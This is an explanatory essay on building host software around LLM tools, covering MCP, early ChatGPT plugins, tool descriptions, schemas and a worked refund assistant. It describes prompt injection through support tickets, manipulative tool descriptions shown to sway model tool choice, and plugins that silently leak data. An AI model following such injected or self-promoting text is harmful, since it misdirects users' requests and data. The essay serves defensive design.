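# Designing the system around a large language model: tool descriptions, permissions and data flow

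## The parts around the model and the path of a tool call

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. On its own it cannot open a mailbox, look up an order or pay anybody. OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins*, its 2023 launch page for connections to outside services, that a model can output text containing useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

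That other process is the host application, the software that assembles the model's input, receives its proposed tool calls and decides whether to run them. A tool is a function outside the model that the host can run at the model's request, such as a database lookup or a payment. Some platforms call tools plugins, actions or apps. The model receives a description of each tool, made up of a name, some prose and an input schema (the machine-checkable list of the tool's parameters and their types). Most developers cannot change the model, but they can design the host, the tools and the routes that data takes between them.

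### The parts and who controls them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which tool servers, programs that each offer one or more tools, present those tools to host applications. A server may run on the same machine as the host or on another company's computers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host manages the connections, enforces security policies and consent requirements, and assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that talks only to that server.

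The developer controls the host. The model usually belongs to a provider, who trains it and may withdraw or replace it. The developer picks a version and writes instructions for it. A tool server can belong to the developer's company, a supplier or a stranger who published it for free.

Most systems also keep text between calls. A retrieval store holds documents that the host can search for passages relevant to a request. In 2023, OpenAI published an open-source retrieval plugin that searched a database of documents and added the best results to the ChatGPT session. Because the plugin had no effects on the outside world, OpenAI considered data authorization and privacy the main risk, and advised developers to load only content they had the right to share in users' sessions. Memory consists of notes that the host saves from one conversation and adds to the context of a later one. Logs record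 what the model read, what it proposed and what the tools returned. The developer normally controls all of these, and the logs will hold a second copy of any private data that passes through the system.

A company can run a part of the system without controlling the text in it, though. For example, it can keep support tickets in a database on its own machines, but every ticket comes from outside the company. Text that someone other than the user or developer could have written is untrusted content, which includes web pages, support tickets and tool results.

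Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This separation is useful, but it applies only to the connections. The replies from all the servers end up in one context, where the model can copy a line from one server's reply into a request to another.

### A support assistant with five tools

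A fictional online shop builds an assistant for its support staff. The assistant's task is to answer a ticket and issue a refund if the shop's policy allows one. The policy is in the retrieval store. The host gives the model five tools.

| Tool | What it does | Whose text comes back | What leaves or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Fetches a support ticket | Anyone who can open a ticket | Nothing |
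| `get_customer` | Fetches a customer's private record | The shop's, with some fields that the customer filled in | Nothing yet, but private data enters the context |
| `search_web` | Searches the public web | Anyone who publishes a page | The query, which goes to an outside search company |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back on an order | The payment system's | Money |
| `send_email` | Sends a message | The mail server's | The message, to whatever address the call contains |

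Each of these is reasonable for a support department to want, but combining them creates a risk. A ticket could mislead an assistant that can only read tickets, but that assistant would have nothing to leak. An assistant that can only send email would never read other people's text that could mislead it.

### One call, step by step

In an invented example, an employee asks the assistant to deal with ticket 4417, in which a customer reports that a 40-euro kettle arrived broken. The host and the model then take the steps below. "Code" marks ordinary software, which does the same thing every time under the same conditions, and "Interpretation" marks the points where the outcome depends on how the model reads the text.

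1. Code: the host collects the tool descriptions and puts them in the context, next to the developer's instructions. With MCP it sends each server a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and input schema of every tool.
2. Code, then interpretation: the host adds the employee's request, and the model reads it. Nobody has defined what "deal with" covers.
3. Interpretation: the model picks a tool, or answers without one. Here it will probably pick `read_ticket`.
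4. Interpretation: the model fills in the arguments, in this case the ticket number, and writes the whole call in JSON, a text format for structured data.
5. Code: the host parses that text and compares it with the input schema. If the developer has written a policy check (code outside the model that allows, refuses or refers to a person each proposed tool call), it runs now. The host then sends the call, and the server runs the function.
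6. Code: the host adds the reply to the context. The model reads the longer context and picks again, until it produces an answer instead of a call.

A refund for the kettle takes at least four rounds of this, one each for the ticket, the customer record, the payment and the email.

In steps 3 and 4, the model only proposes a tool call. OpenAI offered this mechanism to outside developers in June 2023 under the name function calling. Simon Willison's *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that the model returns JSON describing a function call, the developer's code executes the function, and the result goes back to the model. No money moves until the host acts on the model's text, so a shop can enforce a hard limit on refunds if it puts the limit in code at step 5 or in the payment system behind it.

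Step 4 involves interpretation, because the user may not supply every value a call needs. In OpenAI's *GPT Actions*, a guide for developers, a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington DC, and the system answers after making two calls to the US government's weather service. The first call needs a latitude and longitude, which the user didn't give, so the model supplies 38.9072 and -77.0369. The service replies with a forecast office code and grid coordinates, which the model copies into the second call. This is harmless with weather, but in the support assistant, the amount in an `issue_refund` call could come from the order in the customer's record or from a sentence in the ticket, and the finished call would look the same in both cases.

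The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the host pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. Servers *must* validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they return. The host *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before the call, check results and keep a log. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a host can skip the confirmation prompt and still comply with the protocol.

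### What the model saw of Kayak

The travel-search company Kayak was one of twelve outside firms that built the first ChatGPT plugins. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces a simplified version of Kayak's plugin files as they stood on 6 June 2023. The files show how little information a model has to work with.

A plugin consisted of a manifest and an API specification. Kayak's manifest contained separate names and descriptions for the model and for people, the authentication method, a contact address, and links to a legal page and the specification. The specification listed the endpoints (the addresses where Kayak's server accepted requests), with a summary of each and the parameters it took.

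Once a user had enabled the plugin, the platform gave the model the `description_for_model` field and the endpoints. The description was a single sentence that began "Search flights, stays & rental cars" and went on to offer recommendations for places within the user's budget. The flight endpoint had a summary, "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates", and a parameter named `origin`. The parameter's type was `string`, meaning any text, with a note that Kayak would approximate the origin if the request left it out.

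From this the model had to determine whether to use Kayak for a question about a holiday, which endpoint to call and what to send. Software could check that `origin` contained text, but not that the text named the right airport or that Kayak was the right service to ask. The model had no access to the code on Kayak's server, only Kayak's own one-sentence description of what it did, which was not guaranteed to be accurate. Iqbal and colleagues note from OpenAI's documentation that the model might also send data about the user that the user had not typed, such as country and state.

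Kayak's descriptions for people and for the model were nearly the same sentence. But the format kept them in separate fields, so a user could in principle approve one text while the model acted on another.

### From plugins to MCP

OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, and by early June Iqbal and colleagues had collected 268 from its store. On 6 November 2023 the company announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT to which a builder could attach "actions". An action did the same job as a plugin, and according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), developers could define one with the plugin manifest they already had. ChatGPT users could not start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and had until 9 April to finish existing ones, according to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

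Actions are also being phased out. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. Their replacement is a new kind of plugin, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as a bundle of written instructions and connected apps. Developers will often have to rebuild their actions as supported connectors or MCP servers, according to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026).

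Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in late 2024. Unlike a plugin, which was tied to ChatGPT, an MCP server can work with any host that supports the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory alone.

The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), had each client open one stateful session with its server, so that the server could keep information from earlier requests. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions and the opening handshake. Every request now includes the protocol version and a list of what the client supports, so any copy of a server can answer it. The main motive was to make busy services easier to scale, since they no longer have to route each client back to the machine that holds its session.

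The change also matters to someone reviewing a design. A server that still needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, now issues an identifier, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports that this works better than state hidden in the transport, because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to the next. This may well help the model complete tasks, but it also moves bookkeeping from code into step 4, where the model could supply the identifier of the wrong basket. The server therefore has to check that the caller may use the basket. The revision also makes calls easier to control in code, because it puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, where a gateway can read it and block the call without opening the message. It also tightened the rules on authorization.

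### One stream of text

In all of these formats, the tool description ends up in the context, along with the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the refund policy, the ticket and whatever `search_web` returns. The model receives all of it as one sequence.

The host can mark where the instructions end and the ticket begins, and providers train their models to give the developer's text priority. Both measures help, but the marks are part of the same sequence as the text they separate, and the priority is learned behaviour, which tends to have exceptions. Databases can separate instructions from data more strictly. A program can send a query with placeholders and supply the values separately, and the database then treats each value as data whatever it contains. LLMs in general use have no comparable way to receive text that they can read but cannot follow as instructions.

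This allows prompt injection, which is text in untrusted content or a tool description that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. For example, injected text in a ticket could lead the support assistant to propose a refund on an order that arrived in perfect condition. Before OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, its testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.

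Three other terms come from older work on computer security, and they apply here without much adjustment.

- Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the access its present task needs. While the assistant answers a question about opening hours, the host does not offer it `issue_refund`.
- A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that uses it for someone who lacks that authority. The assistant may refund any order and the author of a ticket may refund none, so if a ticket talks the assistant into a payment, the assistant has been the deputy.
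- A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between components that different parties control or that deserve different trust. `search_web` crosses one in both directions, since the query leaves the shop and a stranger's text comes back.

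## What a tool description in natural language does and does not guarantee

The support assistant's model gets its information about `issue_refund` only from the tool's description. Suppose the prose part reads "Refunds an order." Two things can go wrong with this sentence, and either can lead to the same bad refund.

A refund tool's description may be false or incomplete. The code might always refund the full price, even when the call specifies a smaller amount, or it might also close the customer's account. This mismatch exists before any model reads the description, and someone with access to the source code can find it and correct either the description or the code.

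Even when a tool description is accurate, the model may use the tool in a way nobody intended, for example by paying a customer who only asked how refunds work. Better wording can narrow this gap between the description and the model's interpretation of it. But the model interprets the description anew with every request, alongside a different ticket and perhaps a different list of tools, so a correct interpretation on one request does not guarantee a correct one on the next.

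### What code can check

An input schema for `issue_refund` might require an order number and a positive number as the amount. The host's schema check will then reject a call that lacks an order number or gives the amount as "forty", whichever model wrote the call and whatever the ticket contained. The check guarantees only the call's format, so a refund of 40 euros on the wrong order still passes. It also doesn't control what the server does with a valid `amount`, which the server can treat as cents or ignore.

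No comparable check exists for the prose description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no built-in mechanism to verify that a description is accurate, complete or up to date. The host passes the description to the model, which has nothing to compare it with.

The model reads a tool's schema as well as its prose description, so a designer can't assume that only the prose affects which tool it picks. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) worked with metadata for 367,174 MCP tools. Of these, 169 were named `send_email`, and they had 78 different sets of parameters. The researchers gave five models the same email requests and a choice of two tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `to` and the other used `recipient_id`, the models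 picked the `recipient_id` tool in 1 to 10% of trials. When the choice was between `to` and `receiver`, they picked the `receiver` tool in 35 to 51% of trials, which is close to chance.

A likely reason is that `recipient_id` looks like an internal identifier, not an email address. Code that validates the call treats all three names alike. It can therefore enforce the types in a schema, but the model still has to interpret the field names as natural language.

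### Misrouting among the first ChatGPT plugins

Iqbal and colleagues collected 268 ChatGPT plugins in June 2023 and read their manifests and API specifications. Where these suggested a risk, the researchers installed the plugin and tried it in conversation. The plugins are gone and OpenAI has replaced the models behind them, so the results don't describe a current system. They are still useful examples of what can happen, because each case involved a real product in a public store.

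In the plugin description meant for the model, Expedia told ChatGPT to use the plugin for any travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled the plugin alongside those of two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred.

Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon and had the word "Amazon" in its description. ChatGPT used it even when the user had asked for no third-party service.

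Two other plugins, Jio and Tira, could both search the same online beauty shop. The shop ran Tira, and an outside e-commerce company ran Jio. When the researchers enabled both plugins and specified that they wanted to shop from Tira, ChatGPT used Jio.

Tira's description for people mentioned beauty products, but its description for the model did not, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries. With Kayak, such a mismatch between the two descriptions was only a possibility. A user who had read Tira's store page could not have explained why it received those requests.

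The last case concerns AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, which the model did not use. The plugin's description contained an instruction to reply in English. While it was enabled, ChatGPT answered a request in Urdu in English and continued in English for the rest of the session. The developer may well have meant the instruction to apply only to AMZPRO's work, but the host put it into the same context as everything else, and nothing in that context limited the instruction to one tool.

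Expedia's plugin description contained a command, Tira's lacked a word, and Lexi Shopper's contained a word that was accurate but still drew the wrong requests. Iqbal and colleagues counted 12 plugins that could capture requests meant for another plugin and 14 that could capture a whole topic. They did not assume malice, and their evidence comes from individual conversations, so it doesn't show how often such errors occurred.

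OpenAI thanked the researchers and replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the risk extended to users and plugins as well. OpenAI's position is defensible if "security" means that nobody broke into anything. But a user had named a shop and the request went to a different company, and the only safeguard against this was the model's interpretation of a few sentences.

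### Descriptions that do not match the code

A plugin could also stop matching a description that was accurate at first. OpenAI's policy was to remove plugins that changed, but each plugin's code ran on the developer's own server, where the developer could update it without changing the manifest. Many MCP servers work the same way.

Shi and colleagues measured how often descriptions and code disagree in published MCP servers. They treat a tool as a pair (D, C). D is everything the model sees about the tool, including its name and schema, and C is the code. Φ stands for what the tool does, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends elsewhere. Each has a claimed version, which comes from D, and an actual version, which comes from C. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if this condition holds:

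`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

A tool's description is inconsistent with its code if the two differ in function, or if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. The function has to match exactly, so a tool that does less or more than its description is inconsistent. The effects only have to be among those the description discloses. A developer could therefore meet the second condition by listing every imaginable effect, although the resulting description would be of little use.

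Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them all with a tool that searches files.

| Subtype | What the model sees | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
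| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the machine, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

The first four concern the function, and the last three concern its side effects. The model receives the same sentence in five of the seven.

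One tool in the published servers had a description about local weather, but its code looked up exchange rates. A PDF converter that was supposed to work locally uploaded each file to an outside service. A tool that echoed a message also returned a secret key from the server's settings. The most instructive case for a designer is probably a tool for placing orders on a trading exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order before it went through, but the code submitted the order at once. A host developer who believed the description might have left out a confirmation step, thinking the tool already had one.

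Few of these cases require an attacker. They can arise when code changes and nobody updates the description, or when a developer describes a feature and never finishes it. Overclaimed functions were the most common subtype, at 35.40% of all cases, which fits the explanation of unfinished features.

### Checking descriptions with another model

Shi and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker to find inconsistencies in bulk. It parses the source code of a Python server, without running it, and locates each tool. It then collects the tool's entry function and the project's own functions called from there, down to a depth of three. It lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, separately.

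The detector then gives the description and the code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two separate prompts, once to check whether they are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only about the subtype, the detector uses a third prompt containing both lines of reasoning to get a decision.

Asking the question both ways turned out to be necessary. Shi and colleagues checked 400 real pairs by hand and found 197 inconsistent ones. When asked about consistency, the model caught only 47.21% of these. When asked about inconsistency, it caught all of them, but about one in five of the pairs it flagged was actually consistent. The model labeled 153 of the 400 pairs differently depending on how the question was phrased, so the detector can misread text too.

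With all three prompts, 96.00% of the detector's alarms on these pairs were correct (precision), and it caught 97.46% of the inconsistent pairs (recall). Other scanners did much worse at this task, which most of them were not designed for. Agent Scan, which looks for security risks in MCP servers, flagged 50 of the 197 inconsistent pairs, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged 5. A clean report from such a scanner is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

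Shi and colleagues then ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, apparently because the Python toolkit can take the description from a comment in the code and some developers had not written one. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030, which is 11.20% of the tools with descriptions and 9.93% of all the tools. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool, and the 183 servers with three or more accounted for about 60% of the flagged tools.

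The true share may be somewhat higher, because the recall figure is too high for the full collection. Half of the 400 hand-checked pairs came from tools that DCIChecker had flagged, and half from tools it had passed. The researchers found five inconsistencies among the 200 passed pairs. In the full collection, passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If the same proportion of passed tools is inconsistent there, DCIChecker missed nearly 400 inconsistent tools, its recall was about 83%, and roughly 13% of the tools with descriptions were inconsistent. These estimates are rough because they are based on only five missed cases.

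The detector is worst at catching vague descriptions. In a test with artificial examples, it caught all 40 overclaimed functions and all 40 data leaks, but only 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions. A description such as "process local files" is hard to flag because it does not clearly contradict any code that handles local files. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour can depend on runtime conditions and that an LLM's analysis is probabilistic.

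The detector also cannot analyse what happens inside an outside service that the code contacts, or in project functions more than three calls deep. It cannot check a server if the company running it does not publish the source, and its result no longer applies once someone updates the code. A malicious author could in principle put a prompt injection in the code or comments that the detector reads. For the support assistant, a check like this would be worth running on any tool server whose source the shop can obtain. A pass makes it less likely that the description is wrong, but gives weaker assurance than a schema check.

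### When the wording decides which tool runs

Even if every description were true, the model would still have to choose between tools. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how stable that choice is when either tool would do. They took 258 requests from a public function-calling benchmark, each of which needed one tool, and added a second tool with the same interface.

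In one experiment, the two tools also had the same description. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool in the list correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. A model can call both tools or neither, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100.

The researchers then edited the description of one copy, without changing what the tool could do, and tested each pair in both orders. When they added one sentence claiming that the tool was the best one and should have priority, both models used the edited copy correctly more than seven times as often as the original. When they combined several edits, including a longer text, a usage example and claims about popularity and maintenance, the ratio rose to 12.19 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11.22 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B.

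The combined edits changed which tool GPT-4.1 used but barely affected how often it completed requests correctly (80.6%, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical). If the tools are interchangeable, this is mainly an issue of fair competition between suppliers. It becomes a security issue if one of them sends customer data to a company the shop has never vetted, because an ordinary test of whether the assistant completes its tasks would not reveal the difference.

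Ordinary defects in a description, not just manipulative wording, can affect which tool the model chooses. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the defects in the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers into 18 kinds. The most common, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also used. They also counted 3,449 wrong explanations of a parameter and 3,093 missing explanations of what a tool returns.

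To measure the consequences, they generated better and worse descriptions for ten kinds of server and tried each with 100 requests. Clearly stating what a tool does and when to use it raised the rate at which the model selected it by 11.6 percentage points, from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 points. The gain from a clear statement of purpose was largest, at 14.2 points, when the request was short and vague. An employee who types "deal with ticket 4417" is making that kind of request.

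The model could not see the code, so it could not check whether a description was true. The figure for accuracy must therefore reflect the model's response to something in the text that usually goes with accuracy, such as precise explanations of the parameters, which a false description can also have.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model picked the rewritten server for 72% of requests, compared with 20% under an even split. They did not compare this with the same server's share before the rewrite, so part of the advantage may have existed already. Both experiments used only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the servers date from March 2025. Still, the result is encouraging for honest developers, because careful documentation can attract calls without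 boasting. However, the model cannot distinguish such documentation from text that only imitates it.

### The same tests on models from 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeat much of this work with newer models, and the effects persist. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) fixed his hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Praise with no checkable content raised a tool's chance of being chosen by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 points with mini. When descriptions were identical, the first tool in the list had a 72-point advantage. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite bias, picking the first tool only 21% of the time. A host developer therefore cannot assume that a correction for order will still work after a change of model.

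Including a verifiable specification in a tool's description, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped the tool about as much as including a single superlative. A warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that some tools came from commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

The praise sometimes led a model to pick a tool that could not do the task. One request was to email 120 people, with a choice between a tool limited to 3 recipients and one that could handle 500. Nano never picked the 3-recipient tool until Wang added praise to its description, and then picked it in 20% of trials. Across four applications with such numeric limits, the rate of wrong choices rose from 16% to 51%. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered only the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. Wang treats the results as provisional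 until independent raters have finished judging the phrases.

Li and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They changed one part of the description at a time and used a statistical model to separate its effect from that of list order. Each tool gets a score, βx + γ, where x is 1 if the tool has one version of the changed part and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of that version, and γ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. The probability that the language model picks a tool is proportional to e^score, so β translates into a change in the odds.

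Among the effects clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for changes to the schema, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 46, and 1.48 for changes to the server's name, a factor of about 4. Fuller descriptions clearly helped in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task and clearly hurt in none. When the tools differed only in their names, the models often chose the first one in the list.

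Reassuringly, when a request asked for a copy of an email to go to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second. Wording and order matter most when more than one tool could fulfil the request. The support assistant's five tools do quite different jobs, so this effect poses little risk at present. That would change if another department connected a second tool for sending email, with its own supplier and description.

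Neither study included the most capable models available at the time, and Li and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. It is therefore still unclear how far the effects extend to the strongest models.

### Programmers read documentation too

Programmers of conventional software have always relied on prose documentation too, and much of it is wrong. If a payment company describes its refund function inaccurately on a web page, no compiler will detect the error. A programming language fixes what the machine will do, but a person still has to work out from names and documentation whether that is what they want. Iqbal and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast with plugins when they write that conventional applications define their functions in programming languages "without any ambiguity".

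The objection is right that documentation has always been able to differ from the code it describes, but it is less convincing about how descriptions are read. A programmer reads the page, tries the function, discovers that it expects cents, and writes a call that stays the same even if the documentation later changes or disappears. A model instead works out the call again for each ticket, from the descriptions in the context at that moment. If a supplier rewrites a sentence or the shop connects a sixth tool, the assistant may start to behave differently although nobody has changed the host's code.

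These errors are also harder to find than a programmer's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant handles 1,000 refund tickets a month and the model misunderstands the description of `issue_refund` in 1% of them. The shop makes ten wrong payments, scattered over the month, all from well-formed calls. A programmer who misunderstood the same description would write code that got every refund wrong, and would probably notice at the first test.

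Shi and colleagues point out that people who read an app's description can use experience and judgment to make up for its faults before they decide to install the app. Models have some such judgment too, as the email requests with a second recipient showed. But when the model acts on its own judgment, a person may see the description only after something has gone wrong.

### What a better reader could not know

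Better models seem to make fewer mistakes of this sort. Haochuan Wang tested two models on four applications with numeric limits. When the wrong tool's description contained praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked that tool in 68% of the web search trials, 50% of those for running code, 35% of those for calendar booking and 13% of those for data analysis. The larger GPT-5.4-mini picked it in 43% of the web search trials and never in the other three applications.

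More reasoning is not always an improvement, though. Of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues compared, o4-mini, which OpenAI had built for reasoning, was the most sensitive to assertive wording. It used tools with such wording over 17 times as much as competing tools.

Even perfect reading would not let a future model distinguish between two of the file tools in the table above before the first call. One searches for the file and the other deletes it, but their names, schemas and prose are identical. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, the tools are (D, C₁) and (D, C₂), and the model receives D both times, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

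Faghih and colleagues also argue that making models less sensitive to wording can only be a partial remedy as long as a description has no connection to what the tool does. They propose giving the model records of how each tool has behaved in earlier use, either through a trusted third party or through a system in which many agents pool their experience. Such records would be imperfect, since a tool can behave well for a year and then change, but they would come from the tool's behaviour rather than from its author.

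A capable model could also detect some errors from a tool's reply. If it calls a weather tool and gets an exchange rate, it can stop and report the problem. This works only if the error is visible in the reply and has done no harm by then. If a search tool returns the right files but also uploads the query, the reply looks normal, and if a tool deletes a file, the model can detect the loss only after it happens. The host could let the model read the source code beforehand, where it is available, but the model would then be doing the same check as DCIChecker and would miss many of the same problems.

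The shop can therefore expect a stronger model to misread fewer tickets. But to find out what `issue_refund` does, the shop has to read the code, run the tool on test orders, or check the resulting payments.

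## Specifying a tool so that less depends on the wording

Suppose the shop's first version of `issue_refund` has the description "Refunds an order" and a single text field named `request`. The model writes "40 euros for the broken kettle, order 55120" in the field, and the tool's code extracts an order number and an amount. The code would also accept "400 euros".

The shop can move most of these decisions out of the text and into code. It first decides what the tool can do, then defines the fields and checks, and writes the description last, once the code is finished.

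### One kind of change per tool

Because `request` accepts any text, the first version of the tool may do more than pay refunds. If it passes the text to a general order-management function, "cancel the order" or "send a voucher" could also work. The assistant doesn't need to do either for its task, so the shop removes both abilities. If the staff later want cancellations, a developer can add a `cancel_order` tool with its own fields and checks.

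Chrome for Developers (2026) also recommends a single function per tool and warns that overlapping tools make it harder for an agent to pick the right one. The advice comes from its best practices for WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a website offer tools to AI agents in the browser.

Splitting can go too far, though. Levin (2026), in *Proposal*, complains that a typical WebMCP tool generator produces more than 400 tools for a mid-size shopping site, one for each click, form or link. An agent looking for a waterproof jacket then has to find about six of them and call them in the right order. It makes more sense to create a separate tool for each change that the shop would want to permit, limit or log separately, such as a payment, than for steps like opening a menu.

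### Fields and fixed lists

Next, the shop replaces `request` with three fields:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
    "line": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "reason": {
      "enum": ["arrived_damaged", "never_arrived",
               "wrong_item", "none_of_these"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "line", "reason"],
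  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`line` is the item's position on the order, and `reason` must be one of four fixed values. The last setting makes the schema check reject any call with an extra field. The `reason` values are words because the model still has to interpret them. Chrome for Developers gives the example of `shipping="Express"`, which is clearer than `shipping_id=1`.

The schema has no field for the refund amount, so the model can no longer copy one from the ticket. Instead, the tool looks up what the customer paid for that order line. The assistant therefore can't offer partial refunds, such as 10 euros off a scratched kettle, so an employee has to handle them.

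### What schema-constrained output guarantees

Many model providers offer schema-constrained output, often called "structured outputs". A model writes a call one small piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The provider's software excludes the pieces that would break the schema and picks from the rest. When the model reaches the value of `reason`, for example, it can only write one of the four listed values.

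This makes malformed calls rare. The host still needs to check each call against the schema, because providers often support only part of the schema language and a length limit can cut a call short.

Like the schema check, schema-constrained output guarantees only the form of the call. The model can still choose `arrived_damaged` for a kettle that the customer disliked. A constraint can also hide a mistake. Without one, the model might write `changed_mind`, and the host would reject the call. If the output is constrained to the first three reasons, any call the model makes for this kettle will give a false reason and pass the check, so the shop adds `none_of_these`. When the tool receives that value, it pays nothing and refers the case to an employee.

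### Checks in the tool's own code

Chrome for Developers advises developers to "validate strictly in code, loosely in schema", since nothing guarantees that a call will satisfy the schema. A tool that pays out money has little to gain from a loose schema, but the first half of the advice applies to it fully. The tool's code can also consult the order database, which a schema cannot do. In the new version, `issue_refund` takes these steps:

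1. It repeats the schema check, in case a host skipped it.
2. It confirms that the order belongs to the customer whose ticket the employee has open. The host sends the ticket number separately, so the model cannot substitute another one.
3. It confirms that the line exists and that the shop has not already refunded it.
4. It looks up the price and compares the order with the refund period and the limits, which in this invented example are 30 days and 100 euros per customer per month.
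5. It records the refund before sending the payment, in a way that stops two simultaneous calls from both passing step 3.

Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) leaves the same kinds of check to application code, including authorization, exact identifiers and the order of steps. To prevent duplicates, it recommends an idempotency key, a value that identifies a request so that the code can reject a repeat. Here the order number and line together can serve as the key.

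The limit has to apply to a customer's total refunds, because the model can call the tool repeatedly. With a limit of 100 euros per call, the model could still refund 900 euros on an order of ten items at 90 euros each by refunding each item separately.

A check can also enforce an outdated rule. InfoQ (2026) warns that an agent with a stale refund policy "can execute the wrong action cleanly". The shop keeps its refund policy as text in the retrieval store and as numbers in the code. If someone shortens the refund period to 14 days only in the text, the code will still accept refunds after 20 days. One settings file should supply the numbers to both.

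When a check fails, the error message is added to the model's context. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. The model can often correct tool execution errors, so the message should include a next step, for example "This line already has a refund. Tell the customer the date." If the order belongs to somebody else, "No such order for this customer" is enough and reveals nothing about the other person.

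### Checking what comes back

The first version of the tool returned a sentence such as "Refund processed", and the model relied on it when writing to the customer. In MCP, a server can declare an output schema for a tool's results. It must then return structured data that fits the schema, and the host should validate that data. `issue_refund` now returns a `status` (`paid`, `refused` or `needs_review`), a refund number, an amount in cents and a currency. If the payment service fails halfway and the reply has no valid status, the host can stop the model before it tells the customer that the money is on its way.

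For compatibility, the server should also return its structured data as text, but the two can differ. In one of the specification's examples, the structured data lists two users with their ID numbers, while the text is a sentence that leaves the numbers out. A host that validates the structured data should give the model that data, because it hasn't checked the text.

An output schema also limits what a tool can return. A `status` field with three possible values cannot carry a prompt injection. A schema helps much less with `read_ticket`, because the body of a ticket has to remain free text.

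Model Context Protocol warns against confusing a tool's structured results with schema-constrained output. The server produces the structured results, whereas in schema-constrained output a schema restricts what the model writes.

### The description

Only now does the shop write the prose:

> This tool refunds the price of one order line to the customer's original payment method. It is meant for problems that the refund policy covers. The payment is final. The tool refuses lines already refunded, orders outside the refund period and amounts above the limit. Staff handle vouchers, exchanges and goodwill payments. If the status is `needs_review` or `refused`, no money has moved.

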